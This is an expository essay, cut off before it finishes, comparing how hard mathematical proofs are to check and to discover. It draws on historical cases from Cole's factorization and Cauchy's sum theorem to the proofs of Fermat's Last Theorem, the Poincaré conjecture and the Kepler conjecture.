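# Checking Informal Mathematical Proofs versus Discovering Them

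## Why checking a proof is thought to be easier than finding one

A mathematical proof is an argument that establishes a statement from axioms, which are agreed starting points, and from results already proved. Discovering a proof means finding such an argument when nobody has one, while checking a proof means judging whether a written argument succeeds. Most people think checking is much easier, and mathematics is the usual example of a field where answers are hard to find but easy to confirm.

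A result of the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole shows the contrast at its sharpest. On October 31, 1903, at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society in New York, Cole presented this factorization:

2⁶⁷ − 1 = 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287

In 1644, the French friar Marin Mersenne listed 2⁶⁷ − 1 as prime. Given the number's two factors, anyone who can do long multiplication can confirm that he was wrong with about a hundred one-digit products and some addition.

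Finding the factors took far more. Cole (1903), in *On the Factoring of Large Numbers*, describes how he began by collecting "quadratic remainders", the remainders that perfect squares leave on division by 2⁶⁷ − 1. Each one rules out about half of the candidates for a factor. With their help he sifted the first sixteen million natural numbers and found nothing. He then searched for the sum of the two factors instead, where each suitable remainder rules out about three quarters of the candidates. That led him to

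2⁶⁷ − 1 = 381,015,982,504² − 380,822,274,783²,

and since a² − b² = (a − b)(a + b), the factors follow at once.

It is uncertain how long all this took. The familiar figure, "three years of Sundays", usually comes with a story in which Cole does both calculations at the blackboard without a word and sits down to applause. The figure and the story both come from the mathematician and popular writer Eric Temple Bell. In *Hunting Prime Numbers*, the historian Leo Corry knows of no other source for the figure and warns that historians tend to distrust Bell. The society's official account, *The October Meeting of the American Mathematical Society* (1904), lists Cole's paper among ten and puts the attendance at about fifty, but does not mention applause. A computer now does the calculation in a few seconds, according to MacTutor's *Frank Nelson Cole*, so the effort of finding depends heavily on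 the tools available.

Cole's paper mentions that the French mathematician Édouard Lucas had already announced that, by his calculations, 2⁶⁷ − 1 was not prime. Lucas's method does not produce factors, so a reader who doubted him had to repeat a long calculation or take his word for it. Cole's result is easier to check because he gave two factors, which a reader need only multiply.

*Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine* (Hales, 2013) gives a second case of the same kind. In 1769 Euler conjectured that four positive fifth powers never add up to a fifth power. In 1966 a computer search found that 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵. Both sides equal 61,917,364,224, which a patient person can confirm by hand.

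Most theorems can't be checked by a simple calculation. The claim that no fraction squares to 2, for example, covers infinitely many fractions, so squaring them one at a time can't prove it. Proving it takes an argument, and how hard an argument is to check depends a great deal on how its author wrote it down.

### Formal derivations and informal proofs

At one extreme, a proof includes every step. About a hundred years ago, David Hilbert gave an exact definition of such a proof, which Nesterov restates in *Can AI truly prove anything?* (2026). The proof, called a formal derivation, is a list of statements A₁, …, Aₙ in a formal language. Each statement Aᵢ is either an axiom of logic or follows by a stated rule from two earlier statements, Aⱼ and "Aⱼ implies Aᵢ".

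Checking a derivation requires no insight. A clerk or a program goes through the lines in order, comparing each one with the axioms or the earlier lines it is derived from. If every line carries a note of which earlier lines it uses, a derivation twice as long takes roughly twice as much work to check.

Unlike checking a derivation, searching for one may never end. A program can generate all possible derivations, shortest first, and stop when one ends in the desired statement. If the statement has no derivation, the program runs forever, and an onlooker never learns whether to keep waiting. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can correctly determine, for every statement, whether it has a derivation. Lecture notes by Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, also distinguish the existence of a proof from anyone's ability to find it.

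Software can now check formal proofs mechanically. People write the proofs in a program called a proof assistant. Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle and HOL Light are well established, and research mathematicians have quickly taken up a newer one, Lean. The guarantee depends on the kernel, the small part of the program that checks each step. Freer and Subramanian put Lean's main kernel at about 8,000 lines of code. The person, search program or AI system that proposes the steps can be quite unreliable, because the kernel checks whatever they produce. Authors also do not have to start from the axioms each time, because they can build on existing libraries. Mathlib, Lean's community-reviewed library of definitions and theorems, held 266,437 theorems in March 2026.

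Mathematicians seldom write proofs strictly in Hilbert's form, and Nesterov knows of nobody who has tried to submit an article written that way. They write informal proofs, which are meant for human readers and leave out steps that the author expects an expert to supply. A journal sends such a proof to a referee, an expert who judges whether it is correct and worth publishing. The referee has only the text and must work out what is missing from it, even if, as some philosophers hold, every correct informal proof has a corresponding formal derivation. The worry is always that the proof has a gap, a place where the stated reasons do not establish the next claim, even if that claim is true.

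### What a short proof leaves out

The proof that √2 is irrational, meaning that it is not a ratio of whole numbers, is about as short as a real proof gets. A version for readers runs:

> Suppose √2 = p/q, where p and q are positive whole numbers with no common factor. Then p² = 2q², so p² is even. Hence p is even, because the square of an odd number is odd. Write p = 2r. Then 4r² = 2q², so 2r² = q², and q is even as well. So 2 divides both p and q, which contradicts the choice of p and q.

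In *The Shape of Math To Come*, the number theorist Alex Kontorovich (2025) picks out questions that a textbook version of this argument leaves to the reader. One is why we can choose a fraction whose top and bottom are not both even. One answer is that cancelling a 2 makes the bottom smaller each time, which cannot go on forever because the bottom is a positive whole number. Another question is why a whole number that is not of the form 2k must be of the form 2k + 1.

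The reader has to fill in other steps too. Showing that odd numbers have odd squares takes a small calculation, (2k + 1)² = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1. To get from there to "p is even", the reader also needs to know that every whole number is either even or odd, but not both. Showing that q is even then takes the same reasoning again. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) splits the proof into numbered steps so that a checker can judge each one separately, but step 11 still begins "Following the same logic as before".

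A reader who knows some algebra fills all this in without noticing. Formalization makes it explicit by rewriting an informal proof as a formal derivation that a proof assistant accepts. In *Case study*, Mesnard, Payet and Vanhoof (2026) formalized the proof in LPTP, a proof assistant for reasoning about logic programs. LPTP builds the whole numbers from 0 by repeatedly taking the successor, so 4 is s(s(s(s(0)))). They first translated the informal proof almost line by line and labeled the nine unsupported steps GAP so that LPTP would accept them without proof.

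To remove the labels, they stated eight lemmas. One of these, 2² = 4, has its own proof: 0 × 2 = 0, so 1 × 2 = 2, so 2 × 2 = 4. The step from "p² is even" to "p is even" takes one sentence in the version for readers but needed ten further lemmas, including that the number after an even number is odd and that the sum of two odd numbers is even.

That step was also the hardest for the machines. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's strongest model in late 2025, proved most of the lemmas, but it proved this one only after Mesnard and colleagues had spelled out the argument in ordinary language. Two automatic theorem provers, given twenty seconds, failed on it at first. Once the ten lemmas were available, at least one of the provers succeeded. The difficulty seems to have been more in finding the right intermediate facts than in making the deductions between them. Finding those facts was a small act of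 discovery, made while checking a well-known proof.

How much a formal version must add depends on what the checker has to hand:

| Formal version | What it took |
|---|---|
| Lean, built up step by step with an AI model's help (Kontorovich) | 140 lines |
| Lean, using the theorem already in Mathlib (Kontorovich) | one citation |
| LPTP (Mesnard and colleagues) | eight lemmas, then ten more for a single step |

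Proof lengths vary in other systems too. A derivation in *Prove-It* (2020), which describes a proof assistant of that name, has 155 steps, most of them generated automatically. An Isabelle proof in *Magnushammer* (2023) takes about twenty lines, and its difficult step consists of naming two facts from the library and calling an automatic tool to connect them. Human experts differ in the same way, because a specialist cites from memory what a newcomer has to prove. A page that one referee checks quickly can therefore take another a week.

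Omissions can also be harder to fill than they look. *Translating Informal Proofs into Formal Proofs Using a Chain of States* (2025) calls them logical leaps, and gives as an example the inference from a + √b = 2 + √22 to a = 2 and b = 22. Most readers will accept this without proof. It is true for whole numbers a and b, but only because √22 is irrational. If a were anything other than 2, squaring √b = (2 − a) + √22 would express √22 as a fraction. The inference therefore omits a second proof of the kind just given for √2. Software that accepts proofs in the human style has to find such reasons by itself, and *Accepted proofs* (2023) identifies the key difficulty as working out what each missing step requires. Autoformalization, which is formalization done by an AI system, faces the same difficulty.

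A toy calculation suggests how much the size of the gaps in a written proof matters. Suppose a proof has twenty steps, with ten plausible moves at each. Someone searching blindly faces 10²⁰ possible sequences. If the text gives every fourth result, the checker has five gaps to fill, each with 10⁴ possibilities, or 50,000 in all. If the text gives only the halfway point and the conclusion, the total is 20 billion. Mathematicians do not search blindly, so the figures mean little in themselves, but they show why an informal proof usually helps its checker a great deal, and why that help shrinks quickly as the stated results get further apart.

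The calculation also assumes that the missing steps exist. If a claim in the text is false, no steps can prove it, and a referee who fails to fill the gap cannot tell from that failure alone whether the author made a mistake or the referee overlooked a valid argument.

Kontorovich suggests that, in frontier research, checking a paper may not be much easier than producing it. He offers no measurements to support this judgement, and he works in a field of long technical arguments where one wrong minus sign can invalidate the main theorem. The √2 example supports a weaker claim. Its readers must supply reasons, but they can see from each line what those reasons have to establish, a guide the discoverer didn't have.

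### Four things that "checked" can mean

So far "checking" has meant asking whether each step is valid. People also use the word for other judgements, and a proof can pass one and fail another.

One of these is whether the theorem is the intended one. Mesnard and colleagues proved in LPTP that p² ≠ 2q² for natural numbers p and q with no common factor. Their theorem contains no square roots or real numbers, whereas the Lean version in Kontorovich is about the real number √2. A mathematician can quickly see that the two are equivalent, but this takes mathematical knowledge. Statement fidelity is the match between a formal theorem statement, with all its definitions, and the informal theorem. A kernel cannot test it because, as Freer and Subramanian point out, the kernel has access only to the formal statement, not to what the author meant.

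A proof can be correct without its result being new or important. The proof that √2 is irrational is valid and proves what it should, but no research journal would print it. Journals also ask referees to judge novelty and importance, which leaves them less time to check the individual steps.

A proof can be checked without being understood. Kontorovich needed the small fact that the Riemann zeta function, a central object in the study of prime numbers, has absolute value at least 1 at points close to, but not equal to, s = 1. This is obvious to a mathematician because the function grows without limit as s approaches 1. AlphaProof, a system from Google DeepMind, produced a very long formal proof that Lean accepted but an expert in formalization could barely follow. Kontorovich did not mind, because he already knew why the fact was true and only wanted Lean to accept it so that he could move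 on. With a theorem that nobody understood beforehand, mathematicians would learn from such a proof that the theorem is true, but little about why.

Evidence on how much easier checking is, in any of these senses, comes from several sources. One is the historical record of mathematicians finding errors and raising their standards in response. There are also detailed case histories of long or disputed proofs, including that of Fermat's Last Theorem, and surveys, interviews and tests of the people who referee papers. Philosophers have debated how informal proofs relate to formal ones, and formalization projects have gone through published proofs step by step. Since AI systems began writing proofs in large numbers, evidence has also come from controlled tests of those proofs and from the experience of the mathematicians who now have to read them.

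## The historical record: how errors tightened the standard of proof

Arguments that the best mathematical readers of one century accepted as proofs have looked incomplete to those of the next, sometimes because a result turned out to be false. Historians still argue about one such result, a theorem on infinite sums of functions that the French mathematician Augustin-Louis Cauchy published in his 1821 textbook *Cours d'Analyse*.

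### Cauchy's theorem and Abel's exception

A function is continuous if small enough changes in x change its value by as little as one likes, so its graph has no jumps. The sum of finitely many continuous functions is always continuous, and Cauchy claimed the same for infinitely many. According to his theorem, if every term of u₀(x) + u₁(x) + u₂(x) + … is continuous and the series converges, meaning that the running totals settle down to a definite value s(x), then s is continuous too.

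His proof, which Sørensen (2010), in *The Mathematics of Niels Henrik Abel*, sets out, splits the sum into the total of the first n terms, sₙ(x), and a remainder, rₙ(x). If x changes by a small amount α, the sum changes by

s(x + α) − s(x) = [sₙ(x + α) − sₙ(x)] + rₙ(x + α) − rₙ(x).

The bracket is small because sₙ is a finite sum of continuous functions, and the two remainders are small because the series converges, so the whole change is small.

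In 1826 the Norwegian mathematician Niels Henrik Abel remarked in a footnote that the theorem "suffers exceptions". He gave this one:

sin x − ½ sin 2x + ⅓ sin 3x − ¼ sin 4x + …

Every term is continuous and the series converges for every x. Between −π and π its sum is x/2, so the sum approaches π/2 as x increases to π. At π every term is zero, so the sum is zero. Just past π the sum starts again near −π/2, because all the terms repeat with period 2π. The graph is a sawtooth that drops by π at every odd multiple of π.

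The step about the remainders is faulty. At any single point, enough terms will make the remainder small, but the number needed can vary between points. Substituting x = π − t, with t small and positive, turns Abel's series into sin t + ½ sin 2t + ⅓ sin 3t + …, in which no term exceeds t, so the first n terms add up to at most nt. At t = 0.001 the full sum is about 1.57, but the first 500 terms contribute at most 0.5. At t = 0.000001 the same is true of the first 500,000. However large n is, some points near π have a remainder greater than 1. Cauchy needed a single n that works for all points near x, because he had to fix n before he could say how small α must be to control the bracket.

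Uniform convergence repairs the proof. It requires that for every ε > 0 there is a single number N such that |rₙ(x)| < ε for all n ≥ N and every x in the interval. We can then choose N so that the remainder stays below ε/3 throughout the interval, and choose α small enough to keep the bracket for s_N below ε/3. The total change is therefore less than ε.

### How long the flaw lasted

The counterexample was older than the theorem. Sørensen traces the series to a 1754 paper by Leonhard Euler, where it appears as a side result, and to Joseph Fourier's 1822 book on heat.

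Abel saw that the conclusion of Cauchy's theorem could fail, but he did not find the faulty step in its proof. In the same paper he replaced the theorem with a narrower one, on series of the form v₀(x) + v₁(x)α + v₂(x)α² + …, but his proof has the same fault as Cauchy's. He bounds the remainder by a quantity that depends on x, then proceeds as if one bound held for all nearby points. Houzel (2004), in *The Work of Niels Henrik Abel*, points out that this assumes uniform convergence without stating it. Abel tried again in a manuscript from about 1827, but Houzel finds that proof insufficient too.

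Sørensen found little response to the footnote in the 1820s and 1830s. Not until 1847 did George Stokes in Britain and Philipp Seidel in Germany, working independently, identify the kind of convergence that causes the trouble. Cauchy himself came back to the theorem in 1853, after remarks by French colleagues. He took a close relative of Abel's series, sin x + ½ sin 2x + ⅓ sin 3x + …, and evaluated the remainder after n terms at x = 1/n. As n grows, it approaches the integral of (sin x)/x from 1 to infinity, about 0.62, instead of zero, so the series does not meet the condition in his amended theorem. (He printed the integral as 0.6244…; it is 0.6247.)

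Historians disagree about whether the 1821 theorem was false. Cauchy reasoned with infinitely small quantities, and in 1853 he required part of the series to become infinitely small "always". Bascelli, Blaszczyk and colleagues (2017), in *Cauchy's infinitesimals, his sum theorem, and foundational paradigms*, take this to include points infinitely close to ordinary ones, such as 1/n for an infinite n. On that reading, the condition is equivalent to uniform convergence. Katz (2021), in *A Two-Track Tour of Cauchy's Cours*, presents both this reading and the more usual one, in which Cauchy was tentatively working towards the modern definition, without choosing between them. Historians also disagree on whether he changed the theorem in 1853 or only clarified it. Since they still dispute what he meant, a referee in 1821 could hardly have given a clear verdict on the proof.

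### Counterexamples that change definitions

The philosopher Imre Lakatos built a general account of mathematics around episodes like this. His *Proofs and Refutations*, published as a book in 1976, is set in an imaginary classroom where pupils discuss Euler's formula for polyhedra, V − E + F = 2. V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

The teacher offers a proof that goes back to Cauchy. It starts by removing one face and stretching the rest flat. The next step is to cut the remaining faces into triangles by drawing diagonals. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so V − E + F doesn't change. The proof then removes triangles from the border, one at a time. Each removal takes away either an edge and a face, or two edges, a corner and a face, so V − E + F still doesn't change. The last triangle gives 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, and putting back the missing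 face makes 2.

A pupil then produces a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside it, for which the count is 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. A square picture frame gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. Some of the class reply that these are not really polyhedra and tighten the definition to exclude them. Others restrict the theorem to a type of solid that seems safe. Lakatos prefers to go back to the proof and look for the step that fails for the counterexample. Nobody can stretch the hollow cube flat after removing one face, so the theorem must require that the solid can be flattened this way. He analysed Cauchy's sum theorem in the same way, with uniform convergence as the hidden condition. But nLab's *Cauchy sum theorem* also credits him with the view that the confusion came from different conceptions of the continuum.

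Lakatos's dialogue tidies the history and leaves much of the real sequence of events to the footnotes, so it is better evidence of what can happen than of what usually did. The 1820s call for particular caution because, according to Sørensen, mathematicians then often accepted formulas that held "in general", knowing that they might fail in odd cases. Abel wrote of exceptions and added that many similar series existed, as if their number mattered. Later in the century, mathematicians had become stricter about refutation as well as proof, and a single counterexample was enough to refute a theorem.

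### True theorems without sound proofs

In the 1850s, Bernhard Riemann used an unsound argument to reach true theorems. He needed functions that take given values on the edge of a region and satisfy Laplace's equation inside it, as a steady temperature does. To show that such a function exists, he considered the integral of (∂u/∂x)² + (∂u/∂y)² over the region for every function u with the right edge values. This integral is never negative, so its possible values have a greatest lower bound. Riemann assumed that some function attains this bound; such a function would solve the equation. He called the argument the Dirichlet principle, after his teacher Peter Gustav Lejeune Dirichlet.

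But a greatest lower bound need not be attained. The positive numbers, for example, have greatest lower bound 0, but none of them equals 0. On July 14, 1870 (Bottazzini, *"Algebraic truths" vs "geometric fantasies"*), Karl Weierstrass showed the Berlin Academy that integrals can behave the same way. He considered the integral of x²φ′(x)² from −1 to 1, where φ is any smooth function with two different fixed values at those endpoints. Concentrating nearly all the change in φ in a short interval around x = 0, where x² is tiny, brings the integral as close to 0 as one likes. The integral can never equal 0, because φ would then be constant and its values at the endpoints would be equal.

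According to *Ahlfors circle maps and total reality* (2012), Weierstrass had put his objection to Riemann in 1859, and Riemann correctly held that his existence theorems were still true. Weierstrass's example concerns a different integral, so it removed the reason for believing the theorems without refuting them. *Physics in Riemann's mathematical papers* (2017) recounts that most mathematicians nevertheless lost confidence in them. Hermann Schwarz proved important cases by another route in 1870. According to *On the early history of moduli and Teichmüller spaces* (2016), David Hilbert rescued the principle itself in 1900–1904 by proving a form of it that was sufficient for Riemann's purposes, under conditions on the boundary of the region. It took three decades of research to find out whether the gap could be filled, although an example of a few lines had been enough to expose it.

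Cauchy had promised his readers all the rigor that one demands in geometry, which, as Katz explains, meant Euclid's, but even Euclid's first proposition has a gap in its proof. To construct an equilateral triangle on a segment AB, Euclid draws a circle around A through B and another around B through A, then joins a point C where they cross to A and B. All three sides are then equal. But none of Euclid's postulates guarantees that the circles cross. Euclid's five postulates hold in a plane containing only the points whose two coordinates are both fractions. If A is (0, 0) and B is (1, 0) in this plane, C would have to be at height √3/2, which is not a fraction, so the circles pass through each other without meeting.

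Hilbert's axioms of 1899 exclude such a plane, so one can prove that C exists. The proof had had this gap for more than two thousand years, but the proposition was true, and anyone looking at the diagram could see the circles cross. Hilbert must therefore have had some reason to close the gap other than a wrong theorem. The historian Michael Hallett, cited in *Accepted proofs*, thinks Hilbert's approach to axioms owed something to non-Euclidean geometry and the proofs that it is consistent.

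### A definition of proof that makes checking mechanical

The German logician Gottlob Frege wanted to ensure that no unstated assumption could enter a proof unnoticed. In 1879 he published a formal language with explicit rules of inference, and he later used such a language to derive arithmetic from what he took to be laws of logic. In 1902, when the second volume of this derivation was in press, a letter from Bertrand Russell showed him that his axioms contradicted each other. They allowed a set of all sets that are not members of themselves, which is a member of itself exactly if it isn't. Checking Frege's derivations line by line would not have revealed this, because the fault was in the axioms.

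Russell and Alfred North Whitehead tried again in *Principia Mathematica* (1910–1913), which takes more than 300 pages to establish what it needs to prove 1 + 1 = 2. *Accepted proofs* notes that it still relied on three axioms they could not justify. In the 1920s, Hilbert required axioms to be consistent instead of evidently true. A proof from them had to be a formal derivation, which a clerk could check.

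In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent system of this kind can derive every truth about the whole numbers, or prove its own consistency. This ended the hope of finding one that could do both. A given derivation can still be checked mechanically, as Hilbert wanted.

### Teaching and new subject matter

The story that errors drove mathematicians to rigor fits Russell's paradox, but it fits the 1820s less well. By Sørensen's account, most mathematicians of that decade were looking for new results and left the foundations to teachers and experts. Some of the work on foundations came out of teaching, since a teacher often has to explain what experts leave out. Cauchy wrote his book for students at the École Polytechnique in Paris, although quarrels among the staff kept it out of the classroom. In Germany, educational reforms encouraged a rival attempt to put calculus on an algebraic basis.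 Richard Dedekind traced his construction of the real numbers to the calculus lectures he gave in Zürich in 1858, when he found himself appealing to pictures.

Abel wondered why loose reasoning had produced so few false results. He answered that analysts had until recently worked almost entirely with power series, a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + …, for which the old methods did no harm. The sawtooth is a trigonometric series, a newer kind that Fourier had made important. On this view, errors and new subject matter are hard to separate as causes of the stricter standard of proof, because methods that were reliable for familiar objects began to fail on unfamiliar ones.

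We can't tell from the historical record how much each cause mattered or how often proofs were wrong. We know only of the errors that somebody found, mostly in theorems important enough for people to reread. Nobody knows how many proofs from the 1820s were sound, or how many faulty ones fell out of use unexamined. The cases do show that a flaw in a prominent proof can survive for decades among very good readers.

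### The Italian school and the cost of unproved claims

Algebraic geometry, the study of shapes defined by polynomial equations, also combined new subject matter with doubtful proofs. From about 1885 a group of Italian geometers, among them Guido Castelnuovo, Federigo Enriques and later Francesco Severi, developed a theory of surfaces that relied heavily on trained intuition. They constantly counted the points where shapes intersect. For example, a line tangent to a circle meets it at one point, which is counted twice so that the total is two, as for other lines. In higher dimensions it is much harder to decide how many times to count a point. Severi argued in 1912 that topology gave the right number (Dieudonné, 2018, *The Historical Development of Algebraic Geometry*).

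The school's later results became unreliable, and outsiders struggled to tell which had proofs. As late as 1946 Severi published an argument that a surface of degree six has at most 52 nodes, a kind of sharp point, but in 1996 Wolf Barth constructed one with 65. Oscar Zariski, who had trained in Rome, wrote a survey of the Italian theory in 1935. Writing it left him dissatisfied with the proofs, and he began rebuilding the subject with the new abstract algebra.

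André Weil wrote *Foundations of Algebraic Geometry* (1946) partly to "legitimize" the Italian use of intersection numbers. He also needed foundations on which to prove theorems he had announced about curves over finite number systems, where Severi's appeal to ordinary topology does not help. In *The Riemann Hypothesis over Finite Fields* (2015), Milne credits the book with giving algebraic geometry a secure base for fifteen years.

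In their 1993 article *Theoretical Mathematics*, the mathematical physicist Arthur Jaffe and the topologist Frank Quinn used the Italian school as a warning. They argued that when a mathematician announces a theorem with only a sketch of a proof, others cannot tell what is safe to build on. Others also have little reason to supply the missing proof, because the credit has already gone to the person who announced the theorem. A promising area can stall as a result. Jaffe and Quinn proposed that authors label conjectural work clearly and that those who complete the proofs receive a substantial share of the credit. William Thurston, whose work was among their examples, disputed their account the following year.

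Their evidence consists of cautionary tales, but Riemann's theorems are evidence for the other side. His reliance on Dirichlet's principle left a gap that took others half a century to fill, yet *A Brief Survey of the History of the Calculus of Variations* describes the principle's breakdown as very beneficial for analysis. Hilbert repaired the principle by constructing the minimizing function directly, and this became a standard method for proving that solutions exist.

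## How long proofs came to be accepted: Fermat, Poincaré, Kepler and the finite simple groups

Nobody had the job of checking Cauchy's sum theorem, and readers noticed its flaw by chance. A modern journal appoints referees, and for a proof of a famous conjecture it can usually get the best experts in the field. Four such proofs still took years to be accepted, for quite different reasons, while a fifth was accepted in five weeks.

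### Fermat's Last Theorem

Around 1637 Pierre de Fermat claimed that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. False proofs were common. A German prize for a proof drew 621 of them in its first year, 1908, according to Anthropic. Anthropic's AI model Claude formalized a simplified version of the modern proof in 2026.

Andrew Wiles of Princeton wrote that proof, working on it for seven years, mostly in secret. If Fermat's equation had a solution for some prime exponent l, it would produce the curve y² = x(x − aˡ)(x − cˡ). Ken Ribet had shown that this curve could not be "modular", roughly meaning that it could not be matched with a certain kind of highly symmetric function. Wiles set out to prove that every curve in a class containing this one is modular, which would mean that neither the curve nor the solution can exist.

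In January 1993 Wiles told Nick Katz (not the Katz who wrote on Cauchy), an expert on some of the mathematics involved, about his secret work on Fermat's Last Theorem. To go through the argument with Katz without attracting attention, Wiles presented it as a graduate course called "Calculations on Elliptic Curves". Katz told PBS that the students, who did not know what the calculations were for, drifted away within weeks and left him as the only listener. Katz noticed no errors. Wiles announced the theorem in Cambridge, England, on June 23, 1993 (Rubin and Silverberg 1994, *A Report on Wiles' Cambridge Lectures*).

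Wiles submitted a 200-page manuscript to the journal *Inventiones Mathematicae*, whose editor divided it among six reviewers, according to Nautilus' *How Math's Most Famous Proof Nearly Broke* (2015). One of them, Katz, worked through his part with a French colleague, Luc Illusie. Katz did nothing else in July and August. He went line by line and e-mailed Wiles once or twice a day when he did not understand a step or thought it looked wrong, and Wiles would send an explanation or a fix. Late in August, Wiles sent an explanation that did not satisfy Katz, and the next one did not either. By the end of September Wiles knew that he had a serious gap, in material that Katz had sat through in the spring.

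Wiles needed an upper limit on the size of a certain finite group, and he planned to get it from an "Euler system", a linked family of auxiliary objects built up in levels. According to Faltings (1995), *The Proof of Fermat's Last Theorem by R. Taylor and A. Wiles*, this approach got as far as showing that multiplying any element of the group by a particular number η gives zero. That is weaker than showing that the group has at most η elements. For example, there are nine pairs of remainders on division by 3, not three, even though multiplying any pair by 3 gives (0, 0). To limit the group's size, Wiles needed the higher levels of the Euler system, which he could not construct.

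Wiles tried one modification after another through the autumn, and acknowledged the problem publicly only towards the end of the year. In early 1994 his former student Richard Taylor came to help. On September 19, while trying to pin down exactly why the method failed, Wiles saw that the obstacle was just what he needed to fix an approach he had given up three years before. Faltings writes that the new argument goes around the gap rather than closing it. Rubin (1994), in *update on Fermat's Last Theorem*, announced the new manuscripts on October 25. He reported that dropping the Euler system had made the proof much simpler and shorter, and that Faltings had apparently already simplified it further. The *Annals of Mathematics* published the two papers, about 130 pages in total, in May 1995. The Abel Prize (2016) biography of Wiles records no gaps in the revised version.

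Katz's experience is unusually good evidence of the difference between following a proof and checking it, because he did both with the same argument. He missed an error as a listener but found it as a referee, when he had two free months and a reason to question every line. He could also put his questions to Wiles. A referee with only the manuscript could have seen that the step was doubtful, but would have had a harder time learning that Wiles had no justification for it.

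### The Poincaré conjecture

Grigori Perelman never sent his proof of the Poincaré conjecture to a journal, so it never went through ordinary refereeing. The conjecture, which dates from 1904, is that a finite three-dimensional space with no edge can be deformed into a three-dimensional sphere if every loop in it can shrink to a point. In the 1980s Richard Hamilton began working towards a proof using the Ricci flow, an equation that gradually evens out the curvature of a space, much as heat spreads through metal. The difficulty was that parts of the space can pinch off as they change. Perelman worked out how to control the pinching, cut away the affected parts and continue the flow.

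Perelman posted the argument online in three preprints, totaling 68 pages, between November 2002 and July 2003. They also covered a much broader conjecture by William Thurston, which describes every space of this kind. He lectured on the work in the United States in the spring of 2003, and then left others to judge it.

Three pairs of mathematicians wrote out Perelman's proof in full. Bruce Kleiner and John Lott began posting notes in 2003 and released a complete set in 2006. The same year, John Morgan and Gang Tian finished a 473-page manuscript, about seven times the length of Perelman's papers, although it included background and covered only the Poincaré conjecture. Huai-Dong Cao and Xi-Ping Zhu published an account of more than 300 pages that June. The three efforts weren't entirely independent, since Cao and Zhu later acknowledged taking an argument from Kleiner and Lott's notes.

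Kleiner and Lott found incorrect statements and incomplete arguments in Perelman's preprints, but all of them could be corrected with his own methods. For Thurston's conjecture, Perelman had relied on a theorem he promised to prove in a later paper. That paper never appeared, and other mathematicians had to supply the proof. Morgan and Tian's book explaining Perelman's work also contained a mistake, and they corrected the section in 2015 after Abbas Bahri pointed it out.

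The Poincaré conjecture was one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. The institute awarded Perelman the prize in 2010, and he turned it down. According to *Desperately Seeking Mathematical Truth* (Nathanson, 2008), a solution had to appear in a refereed publication and then win general acceptance over two years. Nathanson, a number theorist, took this rule as a sign of how little mathematicians trust a first check. He thought they believed Wiles and Perelman because a "political consensus" had formed around the two proofs, and he asked how many people had checked both.

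The consensus on Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture rested on detailed accounts that six people had written. Anyone who doubted a step could look it up in these accounts. The work took over three years and was closer to writing a textbook than to refereeing.

### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler asserted that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges, which fills about 74 percent of space. Thomas Hales and his student Sam Ferguson announced a proof in August 1998. They reduced the problem to a finite list of possible counterexamples and used computers to rule out every one.

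The written part of the Kepler proof was 250 pages long and was accompanied by more than three gigabytes of code and data. Hales, Harrison and colleagues (2009) report in *A Revision of the Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* that Hales's programs ran to well over 50,000 lines and Ferguson's separate programs to 137,000. One part of the proof involved about 100,000 optimization problems.

The *Annals* had invited the paper and assigned it to twelve referees, led by the Hungarian mathematician Gábor Fejes Tóth. They did much of the reviewing in a three-year seminar in Budapest. The referees could not read all the code, so they studied the logic of the method and tested particular claims, all of which passed. After about four years they gave up. Fejes Tóth reported that he was 99 percent certain the proof was correct but that the panel could not certify it. Thomas (2004), in *Welcome to the maths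 lab*, reports that Robert MacPherson, an editor of the journal, told a meeting at the Royal Society, "We failed." MacPherson quoted the mathematician Ian Stewart, who compared Wiles's proof to *War and Peace* and Hales's to a telephone directory.

Spot checks are a weak way to find an error in a long list of calculations. If exactly one of 100,000 calculations is wrong, a referee who checks 2,000 of them at random has a 98 percent chance of missing it. The Budapest group did better than that, because examining the method covers many cases at once. Still, the 99 percent was Fejes Tóth's judgement of his own confidence and was not derived from an error rate.

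The referees also had reason to be careful because Wu-Yi Hsiang of Berkeley had claimed a proof around 1990, and Hales himself had published counterexamples to it. The manuscript made their work harder, since it consisted of separate papers whose notation did not quite match. Hales and Ferguson had declined to spend another year rewriting it, and MacPherson wondered afterwards whether the panel would have reached a verdict with a clearer manuscript.

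It would probably have taken much longer than a year. Hales recalls in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (2024) that when he later spelled out the argument in more detail, the text grew to nearly 600 pages and he feared it would reach 1,000. He avoided this only because Christian Marchal found a new way of dividing up space in 2007, which shortened the text to about 300 pages but required longer computer calculations.

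The *Annals* published an abridged version in 2005, containing the theoretical part that the referees had been able to check. The full proof appeared in *Discrete and Computational Geometry* in 2006, nearly eight years after submission. Under a new policy, the *Annals* would no longer expect referees to check the computer part of a proof line by line, only to examine how the authors had guarded against error. *Machine-Assisted Proofs ICM 2018 Panel* (Davenport, Poonen and colleagues, 2018) quotes the reviewing service *Mathematical Reviews*, which noted that nobody had managed to check every detail but that most mathematicians assumed the proof was correct.

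Hales was frustrated enough to start a project to formalize the proof, which he and his collaborators completed in 2014. While preparing a more detailed text for the project, they discovered that one argument in the published proof was incomplete. Hales and colleagues supplied the missing reasoning in 2009. The gap was in the written mathematics, which the referees had felt more confident about than the computer calculations.

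### The finite simple groups

Even a panel of twelve could not have attempted to check the proof of the classification of the finite simple groups. A group is an algebraic structure that captures the symmetries of an object. The finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, as the primes are of the whole numbers. According to the classification, each one is of one of three kinds (the cyclic groups of prime order, the alternating groups and the groups of Lie type) or is one of 26 "sporadic" exceptions.

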